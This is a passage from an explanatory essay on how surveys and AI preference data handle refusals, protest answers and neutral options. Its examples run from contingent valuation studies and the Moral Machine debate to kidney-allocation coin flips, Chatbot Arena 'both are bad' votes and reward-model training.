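Imputation did better in the first three tests. The third result is the most surprising, since Heckman's model is supposed to handle answers that go missing because of their value. The model failed largely because the offers were far from a bell curve. It predicted too few very large sums, which have a big effect on the average. Dropping the top 1% of offers reduced its errors, but imputation remained more accurate.

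The last test is closer to most valuation surveys, which often ask about only one good. Without people's answers about other goods, imputation put the hidden group's average at about two and a half times its true value. That is only a little better than assigning the group the average of people who never protested, which would be about $7,400 too high. Imputation therefore worked in the second test because it could draw on what the same people would pay for other health gains.

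Pennington and colleagues then applied both methods to real protesters, whom they defined as people who would not pay and whose only reason was that the government should pay for health care. For the same question, the estimated value of the gain to protesters was $416 with Heckman's model and $3,652 with imputation, compared with $10,807 for everyone else. The overall averages were much closer, at $10,143 and $10,354, because only 6% of people had protested. Counting protesters as zeros would have given an average of about $10,117, almost the same as with Heckman's model.

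Pennington and colleagues find the imputed figure more plausible because it matches the answers of people who protested at some questions but not this one. Those people offered about 35% as much as people who never protested, and the imputed value for protesters was 34% of the others' average. The two figures don't match for every question. When the question was about avoiding a coma, people who sometimes protested offered 93% as much as the rest, but the imputed value for protesters was only 41% of the others' average.

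People who protest at one question and answer another may also differ from people who reject the whole survey. A test that hides known answers can't settle this, because it only works with people who answered. Other evidence is mixed. Pennington and colleagues cite two environmental studies in which protesters valued the good more than other people did and two in which they valued it less.

### The range that the answers allow

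The economist Charles Manski proposed a way to avoid assumptions about why answers are missing. Researchers calculate the result as if every missing person had given the lowest possible answer, then as if everyone had given the highest. If p is the share of protesters, N the average of the others, and L and H the lowest and highest possible answers, the true average is between

(1 − p)N + pL and (1 − p)N + pH

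The width of this range is p(H − L), so doubling the share of protesters doubles the width. Surveying more people doesn't narrow the range if that share stays the same.

The range works well for votes, because the share of protesters who would vote yes must be between 0% and 100%. In Puri and colleagues' Minnesota survey on invasive species, 53.5% of general residents voted yes and 16.4% protested. If the protesters had voted, support would have been between 53.5% and 70%. In the lake group, where 4.3% protested, it would have been between 79.7% and 84%.

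Another 22.1% of the general residents said they didn't know, and treating their answers as missing too raises the upper limit to 92%. Only 19% of the residents who received the survey answered it, and treating the rest the same way would widen the range to about 10% to 98%. Researchers who reject that range as absurd are already assuming that people who never replied at least somewhat resemble those who did.

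The method is much less useful for amounts of money. The cards in the European health survey went up to about $460,000. If that is the maximum possible value, the average for the question about quality of life could be anywhere from about $10,100 to $39,500, because 6% of people protested. Without a maximum, the average has no upper limit.

A median is less of a problem, because one enormous answer moves it no more than a moderately high one. If 18% of people protest, the true median must be between the 39th and 61st percentiles of everyone else's answers.

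Researchers can narrow a range by adding assumptions. Halstead and colleagues, for example, set the upper end at the other respondents' average. Anyone who rejects that assumption can go back to the wider range.

A public consultation about AI could report its results in the same way. In the earlier example, 30% of participants rejected the question and 60% of the rest favoured a rule, so support would be between 42% and 72%. The organiser could not claim a majority without making an assumption about how the people who objected would have answered.

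### Answers that people declined to give

All these methods except the worst-case range produce a specific figure for what protesters would have said. People who refuse to price an eagle may reasonably object that the researchers have invented an answer for them. Similarly, Collins and Rosenberger's estimate of $10.09 may or may not be close to what a clean river is worth to protesters, but it doesn't reflect the view of most of them that someone else should pay.

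The usual reply is that leaving protesters out also assigns them an answer. Removing them implies that they hold the sample's average value, a point Collins and Rosenberger attribute to Halstead and colleagues. A county that multiplies that average by its number of households assigns it to every household that would have protested. Counting protesters as zeros assumes that they place no value on what the survey asked about. With a model, the assumption is at least explicit, and the estimate can use what people did reveal about themselves.

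This reply works against anyone who publishes a total for the whole public, but not against researchers who report what 80% of people would pay and add that the other 20% refused to say. Such a report will be less convenient for officials who need a single total, but it doesn't go beyond what people said.

The objection is also stronger for some protesters than for others. People who want the government to pay for health care may well value a longer life, and an estimate of that value doesn't contradict what they said. All the protesters in Pennington and colleagues' study were of this kind, so imputation is easier to defend there. In New England, researchers could have estimated values for the 63% of protesters who objected to the method of payment, and reported separately how many people refused to put a price on wildlife.

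## Can better design reduce protest without suppressing it?

When fewer people protest, researchers have fewer answers to guess. To reduce protest, they can remove something people object to, such as a confusing scenario or an unpopular tax, or they can ask people to answer despite their objections. Either approach may lower the protest rate, so the rate alone can't show whether people still object. People may name a sum because their worry has been settled or because they are tired of arguing.

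### Removing the cause of an objection

A clearer scenario should help people who are confused or lack information, and Meyerhoff and colleagues found slightly less protest in surveys with longer descriptions. But clarity won't satisfy people who object on principle, such as those who told Frey and Pirscher that animal welfare is a moral question.

People may also raise an objection that the scenario already deals with. *When to take "no" for an answer* (Atkinson, Morse-Jones and colleagues, 2012) describes a 2007 survey that asked 746 people in and around London, Swindon and Oxford whether they would accept higher water bills to reduce the risk of shortages. Most of the money would go on a new reservoir, but the plan also included repairs to leaky pipes. About 15% of those who would pay nothing said that the company should fix its leaks first. Clearer wording would have helped any who had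 missed that part of the plan, but not any who didn't believe the company would do the repairs.

Some doubts are reasonable, and researchers can't honestly remove them by rewording the question. In 2006, Atkinson and colleagues surveyed Londoners about expanding the world's protected natural areas by 30%, with the new sites in developing countries and funded by UK income tax. People in early focus groups worried about corruption and bad management. Conservation experts have similar doubts, and call reserves that are protected in name only "paper parks".

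In that survey, people rated how likely the new areas were to lead to lasting conservation. For each step up the five-point scale, the odds of protesting when they had to choose a sum were about a third lower. This is a correlation, but it suggests that a more credible programme would meet less protest. Making it more credible might require independent inspections, for example, not just a better questionnaire.

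Objections to the payment vehicle look easier to fix, because researchers can propose a different one. Atkinson and colleagues describe a study by Morrison, Blamey and Bennett (2000), who asked protesters follow-up questions and recoded them as supporters if, for example, an acceptable way of collecting the money would satisfy them and they could afford to pay. Such questions are useful because they let people say what would remove their objection. But agreeing that some acceptable method might exist is easier than agreeing to pay a particular sum by a particular method.

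A stricter test would offer protesters the payment method they prefer and then repeat the money question. In the New England wildlife survey, researchers could have asked the people who objected to donations whether they would pay the same amount through taxes or licence fees. The payment method was probably the real obstacle if they agreed, but probably not if they found a new reason to refuse.

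Changing the payment vehicle can also hide a problem with the real project. British water companies recover the cost of new reservoirs through customers' bills. A survey that used an imaginary charitable fund instead might draw little protest, but the company would still face the objection when the bills arrived.

### Asking people to set an objection aside

An entreaty is a short text that asks people to answer the money question despite their objections. Researchers adapted the idea from "cheap talk" scripts, which warn people that they tend to overstate what they would pay when the payment is imaginary. Earlier attempts to reduce protest with entreaties had mixed results. Atkinson and colleagues cite a 1984 American study on water quality in which protest rates hardly changed, and a Swedish study on power cuts in which fewer people offered zero.

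Atkinson and colleagues tried entreaties of about half a page in both their surveys. In the survey on protected areas, they put the text before the money questions in about half the questionnaires. They wrote that some people refuse to pay because they doubt the expansion is possible or fear that corruption would divert the money. They accepted these concerns as valid, but explained that such refusals meant they could not tell what the wildlife was worth to people. They therefore asked readers to "set aside any doubts" and consider the value of the result.

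In the water survey, interviewers used a similar text only with people who had already protested. They asked these people to put aside their concerns about water companies and the government, then asked whether they wanted to reconsider.

| Result | Without the entreaty | With the entreaty |
|---|---|---|
| Protected areas: protesters | 53 of 299 (17.7%) | 35 of 302 (11.6%) |
| Protected areas: true zeros | 43 of 299 (14.4%) | 33 of 302 (10.9%) |
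| Protected areas: average yearly payment | £40.19 | £40.35 |
| Water supply: protesters | 187 of 746 (25.1%) | 131 of 746 (17.6%) |
| Water supply: average yearly payment | £25.30 | £25.00 |

Protest fell by about a third in each survey, while the averages, which leave out protesters and outliers, hardly changed. This is weaker evidence that the method is harmless than it seems. Offers for protected areas varied so much that the entreaty could have raised or lowered the true average by nearly £10. In the water survey, the average could have changed only slightly, because the 56 people who changed their answers made up only 9% of those included afterwards.

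The fall in true zeros for protected areas is a possible warning sign. People who can't afford to pay, or who don't care about conservation, aren't protesting, so the entreaty should not have affected them. The fall could be due to chance, but Atkinson and colleagues accept that the entreaty may have made people more willing to offer money in general. They also suggest that some people counted as true zeros in the other group were really protesters.

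The reasons people gave for refusing slightly favour a more targeted effect. About 15 people without the entreaty and 14 with it objected that the payment should be voluntary or the money should come from elsewhere, which the text did not mention. The number who mentioned corruption or doubted that the programme would work fell from about six to three. These numbers are too small to settle the matter, and the two declines account for only a few of the 18 protests that disappeared.

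The water entreaty could not have resolved most objections, because it contained no new facts about leaks, profits or who should pay. In it, researchers asked people to consider the value of a reliable water supply separately from their opinion of the company. That is a fair request if the researchers want to value the supply itself, and people can agree to it while objecting as strongly as before. But people could have taken it as a hint that their first answer was wrong. Atkinson and colleagues recognise this danger and regard entreaties as a last resort.

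The 56 people who changed their answers offered about £22 a year on average, compared with £27 for people who had agreed to pay at once. A statistical model based on income and other traits had predicted that they would offer about £34, while the same kind of model put their actual offers at about £26. These amounts don't show whether they named a small sum to satisfy the interviewer, or whether people who distrust the water industry really value its projects less than others with similar incomes do.

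People who found the survey difficult overall were more likely to change their minds after the entreaty. It may have cleared up their confusion, or confused people may be easier to push. There was weak evidence that people stuck to their refusal if they thought the way of securing the water supply mattered as much as the supply itself. Asking them to ignore the method would not address their objection.

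The main weakness of the water experiment is that every protester heard the entreaty. Researchers can't tell how many would have changed their answers anyway, because there was no group of protesters whom interviewers simply asked again. The pressure was also one-sided, since interviewers never asked people who had agreed to pay to think again about leaks and company profits. Some of them might then have withdrawn their offers.

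### Testing whether the objection has gone

The simplest test would be to repeat the debriefing question. Atkinson and colleagues do not report asking the 56 people whether they still objected. Someone might have answered, "I hadn't realised that they would fix the leaks too", suggesting that the objection was resolved. Someone else might have said, "They should still pay for it out of their profits, but you wanted a number." In that case, researchers should record both the number and the objection. People may be too polite to tell an interviewer that they felt pressured, so it would be better to let them answer in private.

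As a second check, researchers could assign the entreaty at random and then have everyone rate the same protest statements on an attitude scale. If the entreaty resolved people's objections, those who read it would agree less with the statements. If it only persuaded them to set their objections aside, fewer people would offer zero, but agreement with the statements would stay about the same.

A developer that consults the public about AI could write its own entreaty, asking people to set aside whether a company should make a chatbot's rules and just say which answer is better. Their choices might be sincere and useful. But the developer would still need to report how many people denied its right to make the rules, because the entreaty doesn't answer that objection.

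### An entreaty with some reassurance

Some entreaties do give people information that could resolve an objection. Bonnichsen and Ladenburg (2009) report in *Using an Ex-ante Entreatry to Reduce Protest Zero Bias* that a short text significantly reduced protest zeros in a health survey and did not seem to affect people's preferences. Bonnichsen and Ladenburg (2015) give more detail in *Reducing status quo bias in choice experiments*. They mailed questionnaires to 1,200 people in Sweden who wear an ostomy pouch, which collects waste through a surgical opening in the abdomen. People repeatedly chose between their current pouch and two alternatives with different features and an extra monthly cost.

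Half of the questionnaires included the entreaty. Patients who received it were told that they would not have to pay the cost and that their answers would not affect reimbursements in Sweden, but were asked to choose as if the cost were real. Patients who refused for fear of losing their reimbursements would have had good reason to drop that objection if they believed this. But telling people they will never have to pay gives them less reason to think carefully about the price.

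It is unclear how much, if at all, this entreaty reduced protest. The sample sizes in the 2015 paper imply that about 48% of 223 people protested without it and 43% of 242 with it. That difference could easily be due to chance, although the paper cites the 2009 article as finding a significant one. The 2009 article reports that the entreaty did not appear to change preferences, while the 2015 paper reports that people who read it were generally willing to pay less.

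The 2015 paper also offers a way to judge the quality of the answers that remain after researchers remove protesters. A person whose pouch leaks ten or more times a month has a strong reason to want a new one. In the group that read the entreaty, such people chose to keep their current pouch about 45% less often than similar people whose pouches rarely leaked. In the other group, the difference was about 22% and not statistically significant. The entreaty may have encouraged people to think about the pouches instead of the payment, but chance could also explain the gap between the groups.

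### Letting people decline

Researchers can also let people decline the question openly. The NOAA panel suggested adding an explicit no-answer option to valuation surveys. *Referendum Design and Contingent Valuation* (Carson, Hanemann and colleagues, 1998) tested this advice with the questionnaire the State of Alaska had used to value the damage from the Exxon Valdez oil spill. People could say they would vote for the programme, vote against it, or not vote. When Carson and colleagues counted "would not vote" as a vote against, the extra option changed neither the split between for and against nor the estimates of willingness to pay.

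This suggests that most people who chose "would not vote" would have voted against the programme if forced to choose, unless shifts in opposite directions cancelled out. A survey without the option would then have recorded these people as ordinary opponents. Adding the option lets researchers see how many people decline, without distorting the estimate.

Researchers still have to decide how to count the new answers. Removing abstainers instead of counting them as opponents would raise reported support, so researchers should publish how many people chose each of the three answers.

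The wording also affects what people can express. Someone who chooses "would not vote" may be undecided, indifferent or opposed to holding a vote at all. Someone who wants to object to the organiser but has only "would not vote" as a way to do so might vote against the programme instead. Researchers therefore need to ask why people declined, just as they ask why people offered zero.

People may refuse more readily at an early question than at a later one. Atkinson and colleagues first asked whether people would pay anything in principle, and only those who did not say no went on to choose a sum. In the water survey, 180 of the 187 protesters refused at the first question. In the survey on protected areas without the entreaty, 12 of 53 did. Atkinson and colleagues think people expressed their anger about water companies at the first opportunity, while most people supported conservation in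 principle and began to worry about the details when they had to put a value on it.

They also wonder whether asking people if they would pay anything in principle makes protest too easy, perhaps because a quick "no" saves them the trouble of thinking about an amount. But without that question, some people who would have refused might choose a low sum just to finish the interview. Researchers could test this by randomly including or omitting the question and asking everyone about their objections at the end. If the people who weren't asked it gave fewer zeros but had just as many objections, omitting the question would have hidden protest instead of preventing it.

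### Discussing the question in a group

In deliberative monetary valuation, people discuss a proposal in a group before they state what it is worth. A citizens' jury is a small group that hears evidence and makes a recommendation, which doesn't have to include a price. Both methods offer some of the discussion that people asked for in the British interviews by Clark, Burgess and Harrison.

Discussion can resolve objections that come from missing information. People can ask who would check that the money reaches a nature reserve, or whether a water company has already promised to fix its leaks. But discussion can also raise new objections when one participant notices a flaw that the others missed. So protest might rise because people understand the proposal better, and it might fall because they feel reassured or because nobody wants to hold up a group that seems ready to move on.

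Brouwer and colleagues found support for combining surveys with group discussion, but their findings don't show which of these effects is stronger. To find out how discussion affects protest, researchers would need to ask people privately, before and after the discussion, whether they would pay and what they objected to. They would also need a comparison group that received the same information without the discussion. They could ask both groups again a few weeks later, when participants would feel less pressure to please others in the room.

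Researchers would also have to decide what counts as an answer. Suppose officials ask a jury what a wetland is worth, and the jury recommends protecting it by law whatever the price. An analyst who records only sums of money would enter a missing value, even though the jury gave the officials a clear recommendation and possibly its reasons.

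## What do forced choices about AI hide?

A forced choice shows which of two options people pick, but not how many would have refused both. It can also make a weak preference look strong. The evidence comes from surveys about driverless cars and kidney transplants, and from public votes on chatbot answers.

### Whom should the car spare?

In each Moral Machine dilemma, visitors to the site must choose whether a car stays on course and kills one person or group, or swerves and kills another. The 2018 study of the site used 40 million decisions by 2.3 million people, according to *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman, 2025). Visitors most strongly preferred to save people over pets, more lives over fewer and the young over the old. They also tended to save women, fit people and people of high social status.

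The two outcomes differed in at least two ways. As in a choice experiment, the researchers used many such choices to infer how much each difference mattered. Visitors could not answer that the car should ignore a person's gender or status.

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested what happens when people are offered such an answer. In April 2019 they asked people in the US and the UK how self-driving cars should act, with a separate question for each difference between the people whose lives were at stake. A randomly chosen group of 1,129 people had to say, for example, whether the car should kill men to save women or kill women to save men. Another 1,223 could also answer that it should treat the lives of men and women equally.

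In the first group, 87.7% chose to save women. In the second, 97.9% chose equal treatment, which leaves about 2% who wanted the car to favour either gender. Equal treatment was the most common answer to seven of the eight questions, all except whether to save more lives or fewer.

Bigman and Gray recruited 3,003 people and, as their preregistered plan required, removed 647 who failed at least one of three attention checks. One check asked whether people had been able to choose equal treatment. Someone who overlooked that option, and therefore chose to save women, could fail the check. Removing such people would inflate the support for equality, but not by enough to explain the result. If half the recruits started in each group, the equality group began with about 1,500 people. Even if everyone removed from it had rejected equal treatment, about 80% would still have chosen it for gender and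 63% for age.

A second study tested whether people liked the third answer because it didn't mention killing. It reworded the answer to say that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Among 843 Americans, 92.6% chose this answer for gender, 88.8% for fitness and 84.7% for status, but for lawfulness, 53.1% preferred to spare people who obeyed the law.

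In a third study, 993 Americans chose which of two self-driving cars to allow on the road. One car's decisions depended only on features of the situation, such as the number of lives at stake, while the other's also depended on people's age, gender and status. The first car received 89.9% of the votes. This was also a forced choice, because participants could not reject both cars.

### The defence of the survey

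Awad, Dsouza and colleagues accepted that their Moral Machine study gave people no way to ask explicitly for equal treatment. But in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, they argued that Bigman and Gray's method had its own bias, because the first two answers mentioned killing while the third, equal treatment, had only pleasant associations. They argued that an equally accurate version of the third answer would have the car "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". They added that when Bigman and Gray changed the wording in their second study, the share choosing equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions.

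Some of that fall may be due to differences between the samples rather than the wording. The first study used samples designed to resemble the British and American populations, and the second used volunteers from an American online panel. Nobody assigned people to the two wordings at random.

Awad and colleagues also noted that visitors to the site could have ignored a trait when choosing. If millions of people had ignored age, it would have ended up at the bottom of the ranking. That is true if nearly everyone ignores the trait, but an average can't show how many people did. Suppose women survive 12 percentage points more often than men. This could happen because everyone leans slightly towards saving women, or because 12% of people always save women and the other 88% ignore gender. Both populations would produce the same average, but most people in the second would want a car that ignores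 gender.

The strongest part of the defence used previously unpublished data. After 13 dilemmas, visitors could choose to explain their decisions by moving nine sliders, one for each kind of difference. The age slider ran from a baby to an elderly person, and its midpoint meant treating them equally. The analysis covered 585,531 people who moved at least one slider.

When people used the sliders, they kept four of their strong preferences from the dilemmas, which were to save humans, more lives, the young and pedestrians who were crossing legally. For four weak preferences, including saving women, the most common slider position was equal treatment. The only clear mismatch was on status, where people had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas but most often set the slider to equal treatment. Awad and colleagues suggest that the dilemmas revealed a bias that people would not want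 anyone to act on.

However, the site started each slider at a rough estimate of the person's preference, based on the choices they had just made. This may have kept some people close to their earlier answers, although the pattern was similar among people who had moved the relevant slider. The result on status is especially convincing because people had to move the slider away from its starting position to produce it. The people who used the sliders had also completed 13 dilemmas and volunteered for more, so those who objected to the whole exercise had probably left.

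The two sides disagree less about gender than 87.7% suggests. Awad and colleagues class the gender preference as weak. In Bigman and Gray's forced question, the victims differed only in gender, so even a slight preference was enough to decide the answer.

### Equal chances and impartial rules

A programmer can't work out from "treat them equally" what the car should do. Paulo and colleagues, including Bigman from the original critique, prefer the term "impartiality". A decision is impartial about gender if gender doesn't influence it, and many different rules meet that condition.

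For example, suppose a car is heading for a woman and could swerve into a man. If it picks at random, both have the same chance of survival. If it never swerves, the woman dies because of where she is standing. Never swerving is impartial, since her gender plays no part, but it doesn't give the two people equal chances.

Paulo and colleagues gave 102 people nine dilemmas, which combined three pairs of victims (a man and a woman, a doctor and a homeless person, a child and an elderly person) with three impartial rules. In each, people could save one victim, save the other, or choose the rule. They chose the rule 76% of the time when it was to stay on course, 67% when it was to pick at random and 61% when it was to alternate between the two kinds of victim.

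The alternation rule was explicit that the car would kill the doctor in some crashes and the homeless person in others. Most people still chose impartial rules for gender and status, so the absence of the word "kill" can't be the main reason for impartial answers. The table compares the share of people who wanted the car to ignore each trait with the slider results.

| Trait | Bigman and Gray's second study | Paulo and colleagues | Most common slider position |
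|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 92.6% | 89.5% | Equal treatment |
| Social status | 84.7% | 73.5% | Equal treatment |
| Age | 61.1% | 41.2% | Towards saving the young |

The exchange shows that most people in these samples did not want a car to consider gender or status, although the forced choices suggested that they did. It remains unclear whether most people wanted a car to ignore age, because support for equal treatment ranged from 77.3% in Bigman and Gray's first study to 41.2% in the much smaller study by Paulo and colleagues.

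None of these studies measures how many people reject the question. Choosing equal treatment still means choosing how the car should act. Someone who thinks no company should program such choices might pick equal treatment as the least bad answer and then be counted as a supporter of impartial cars.

### Flipping a coin for a kidney

Some people would rather not decide. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking and number of young dependants. One group of 60 people had to choose a patient in each of 15 cases. Another group of 62 could flip a coin instead.

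| Group | Votes for the more popular patient | Votes for the other patient | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced to choose | 751 | 149 | Not offered |
| Allowed to flip a coin | 581 | 74 | 275 |

An analyst could drop the coin flips or split each one evenly between the two patients. The more popular patient gets 89% of the vote if they are dropped and 77% if they are split, compared with 83% in the group that had to choose. McElfresh and colleagues found that neither method matched the forced-choice result. Their test probably overstates the certainty of this finding, because a standard chi-squared test treats all the answers as independent, and each person gave 15.

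If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 71% of the coin flips would have gone to the more popular patient in a forced choice. The people who flipped coins leaned towards one patient, but less than those who were ready to choose. Dropping the coin flips therefore causes selection bias, just as dropping protesters can.

Small differences between patients show most clearly what a forced choice can hide. McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. When people had to choose which patient should get a kidney, they overwhelmingly chose the lighter drinker. When they could flip a coin instead, most did. A hospital that programmed its software from the forced answers would penalise patients for one extra drink a week, which most participants apparently did not want.

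Like a "would not vote" answer in a valuation survey or a "pass" in online statement voting, a coin flip can mean several things. McElfresh and colleagues therefore wrote a mathematical model for each of several meanings. Every model gives each of the three answers a score, and

chance of an answer = e^(its score) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all three answers

The models differ in how they calculate the scores. In one, a coin flip is likely when the two patients have nearly the same value. In another, it is likely when both patients seem very deserving, and in a third, when neither seems deserving enough. A fourth covers people who refuse to choose unless one patient is better in every respect.

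The researchers fitted the models to 106 people who had chosen to flip the coin at least once in 40 comparisons. The model based on similar patients predicted best for 29 people, and the one based on two deserving patients for 22. A neural network predicted best for another 30, but it doesn't show why they flipped the coin. Each model was fitted to only 20 answers per person, so it is uncertain which model best describes any individual. Still, the results count against the common assumption that people are undecided only when the options are about equally good.

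Someone who chooses the coin flip has not rejected the premise, because they accept that one of these two patients should get the kidney and that chance may decide. Someone who thinks doctors should choose on medical grounds alone has no suitable answer in either version of the survey.

Later research suggests that forced answers to hard cases are partly random. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people about the same kidney cases in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In controversial cases, people changed from their usual answer about 10% to 18% of the time on average, and more often when they found the decision difficult. In the larger study's uncontroversial cases, they did so at most 1% of the time.

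Many researchers still use a format that hides when someone values both options equally. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) describes a standard set-up that records 1 if the person values the first option more and 0 otherwise, so someone who values both equally gets the same code as someone who prefers the second.

### What a pairwise comparison can measure

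Developers who train chatbots on people's comparisons commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives each answer a value. If the values of two answers are a and b, then

chance that people pick the first = e^a ÷ (e^a + e^b) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a − b))

The second form shows that only the difference between a and b matters. Adding the same number to both values leaves every prediction unchanged, so researchers can use comparisons alone to estimate how much better one answer is than another, but not whether either is good. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, similarly warns against reading the raw score from a model trained this way as an absolute measure of value.

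An outside option makes the level visible. Suppose people can also refuse both answers, and give refusing a value of 0. Since e^0 is 1, the formula becomes

chance that people refuse both = 1 ÷ (1 + e^a + e^b)

The table applies this to two pairs of answers.

| Values of the two answers | Refuse both | Pick the first | Pick the second | First answer's share among those who pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
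| 2 and 1 | 9% | 67% | 24% | 73% |
| −2 and −3 | 84% | 11% | 4% | 73% |

In the first case nearly everyone finds at least one answer acceptable, while in the second most people want neither. A data set that contains only the picks doesn't show this difference, because 73% of those who choose take the first answer in both cases.

The calculation also assumes that the people who refuse would split 73 to 27 if they had to choose. The kidney survey casts doubt on this. In that survey, 89% of the people who were willing to choose picked the more popular patient, but the comparison between groups implies that only about 71% of those who preferred to flip a coin would do so if forced to choose. People who refuse may therefore choose differently from willing choosers, and the formula can't show by how much.

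### When people reject both chatbot answers more often

Votes on Chatbot Arena show that the share of voters who reject both answers can rise while the preference between them stays the same. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* analyses 1.26 million of these votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. The site names the models only after the vote, so their reputations can't sway voters.

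During 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair of models rose by 1.91 percentage points a month. Yet among people who picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend. In 14 pairs that people judged often in both years, the share rejecting both answers rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, with an increase in every pair.

The study explains this by proposing that voters reject both answers when even the better one falls below their threshold for what is acceptable. As people get used to better chatbots, the threshold rises, and the same pair of answers fails more often. Two findings support this explanation. The same voters rejected both answers more often over time, and people who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote.

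The data don't include the text of the prompts, so other explanations are possible. People may have asked harder questions in ways the researchers couldn't see. But controlling for the language, topic, difficulty and length of the prompts, among other things, only reduced the trend for the whole period from 1.71 to 1.57 points a month.

A ranking based only on winners would miss a rise in how often people rejected both answers. The rate went from 19.4% of all votes at the start of the period to 20.6% at the end, even though the models on the site improved so much that an average one from August 2024 would be expected to beat an average one from May 2023 about 78% of the time.

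### What happens to ties and "both are bad"

Most published methods for ranking chatbots make little use of ties and "both are bad" votes. According to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025), Chatbot Arena counts a tie as both a win and a loss, though researchers could also drop ties. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) treats a tie as half a win for each model and leaves out "both are bad" votes.

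Suppose 60 of 100 people prefer the first of two answers, 20 prefer the second and 20 say both are bad. If researchers drop the last group, the first answer gets 75% of the vote. If they count those votes as ties, with half a vote going to each answer, it gets 70%. Neither figure shows that a fifth of the people rejected both answers.

The company that runs the site still uses the Bradley–Terry model. LMArena's *Arena Rank* describes the software behind all its leaderboards as an implementation of that model but does not explain how "both are bad" votes enter it. In March 2026 the company also began turning some ordinary chats into comparisons between two AI models. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) states that the company excludes comparisons where the user skips the vote, so every vote collected this way picks a winner. People may skip because they are busy, see no difference or dislike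 both answers, and the leaderboard excludes all these cases alike.

Forced choices may do little harm when the goal is to rank models. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) corrected the standard statistical model on 1.8 million Arena votes. The corrected version predicted new votes better, mostly because it allowed for ties, but the leaderboard order barely changed. A ranking only has to show which model is better, so anyone who wants to know whether people accept the models' answers needs the votes that rankings leave out.

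Training has a similar gap. Developers train the model that predicts people's picks, called a reward model, by minimising

loss = −log [1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of the preferred answer − score of the other))]

The method's loss is small when the preferred answer scores much higher than the other. Each example needs a preferred answer, so the method cannot represent ties, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists as its first limitation. A developer who has collected ties or "both are bad" votes must drop them, convert them into something else or change the formula. It is unclear how the largest developers treat such votes in their training data.

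The outside-option formula offers one way to use them. For a pair that someone refused, the loss would be

loss = log (1 + e^a + e^b)

where a and b are now the two scores. Reducing this loss pushes both scores down, and pushes harder when the model had expected people to accept one of the answers. The scores would then have a meaningful zero, since an answer above 0 would be one that people prefer to refusing.

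Some recent methods partly address this problem. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) analyses comparisons using a model with an outside option, in which a judge first decides whether a feature of the answers is worth mentioning and then which answer wins on it. This distinguishes features that are irrelevant from features on which the answers are equal, but a judge who skips a feature has not rejected the answers. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) places Bradley–Terry within a broader family of reward models, but the basic quantity is still the chance that a chosen answer beats a rejected one.

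A small experiment trained language models on the third answer. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) trained four open models on 3,960 kidney decisions from the survey by McElfresh and colleagues, including the coin flips. The best model correctly predicted 45% of people's answers before training and 66% afterwards.

None of the four models chose the coin before training. All of them could afterwards, but often did so in the wrong cases. More than 60% of their coin flips came where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped a coin. Some of this error was unavoidable, because people who see the same two patients may differ in whether they are willing to choose, and the models were given only descriptions of the patients, with nothing to identify whose answer they were predicting.

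Training on refusals also creates new problems if people become pickier over time. A "both are bad" vote from 2023 would then mean something different from one from 2024, and a developer who combined them would give the scores a shifting zero point. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* partly corrects for this by estimating the monthly change from pairs that didn't include a given model and subtracting it from that model's results, which reduced the average trend from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. A developer could similarly keep showing people some old, unchanged answers as a reference.

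A harder problem arises when people object to something other than the answers. Someone who thinks a company has no right to set a chatbot's rules might click "both are bad" because no other button is closer to their view. The new formula would then lower the scores of two answers that the person may have found good. To avoid this, developers would have to ask people why they refused and train only on objections to the answers.

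### Dropping neutral answers from language models

Researchers who question language models about values must also decide how to treat answers that favour neither side. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared what 24 models favour in the abstract with what they choose in specific dilemmas. The researchers asked each model which of two values, such as privacy or truthfulness, matters more, and ranked 16 values by how often each won. They then ranked the values again using the model's choices in 3,000 dilemmas. A correlation of 1 between the two rankings means they are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

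When the models had to pick a side in both the abstract questions and the dilemmas, the correlation between the two resulting rankings was about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta. It rose to about 0.7 when the researchers let the models answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract questions and dropped those answers from the ranking. When they also allowed and dropped neutral answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models.

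The same model can therefore look consistent or inconsistent depending on which answers researchers allow and then remove. Mahajan and colleagues think that dropping neutral answers to the abstract questions filters out weak preferences and leaves the ones that guide the model's choices. This is plausible, but depending on the model, 48% to 100% of the abstract answers were neutral, so a ranking uses at most about half of the comparisons. In the dilemmas, some models were neutral so often that too few choices remained for a reliable ranking. Mahajan and colleagues conclude that researchers should model neutral answers explicitly instead of discarding them.

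A neutral answer from a language model may also reflect the format of the question. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, gave four models lists of preferences and asked them questions, some of which the lists left open. The models often gave definite answers to the open questions. Adding the option "there is not enough information to decide" helped Gemini 2.5 Pro recognise these questions, but it led Claude Sonnet 4.5 to pick that option even when the lists contained the answer.

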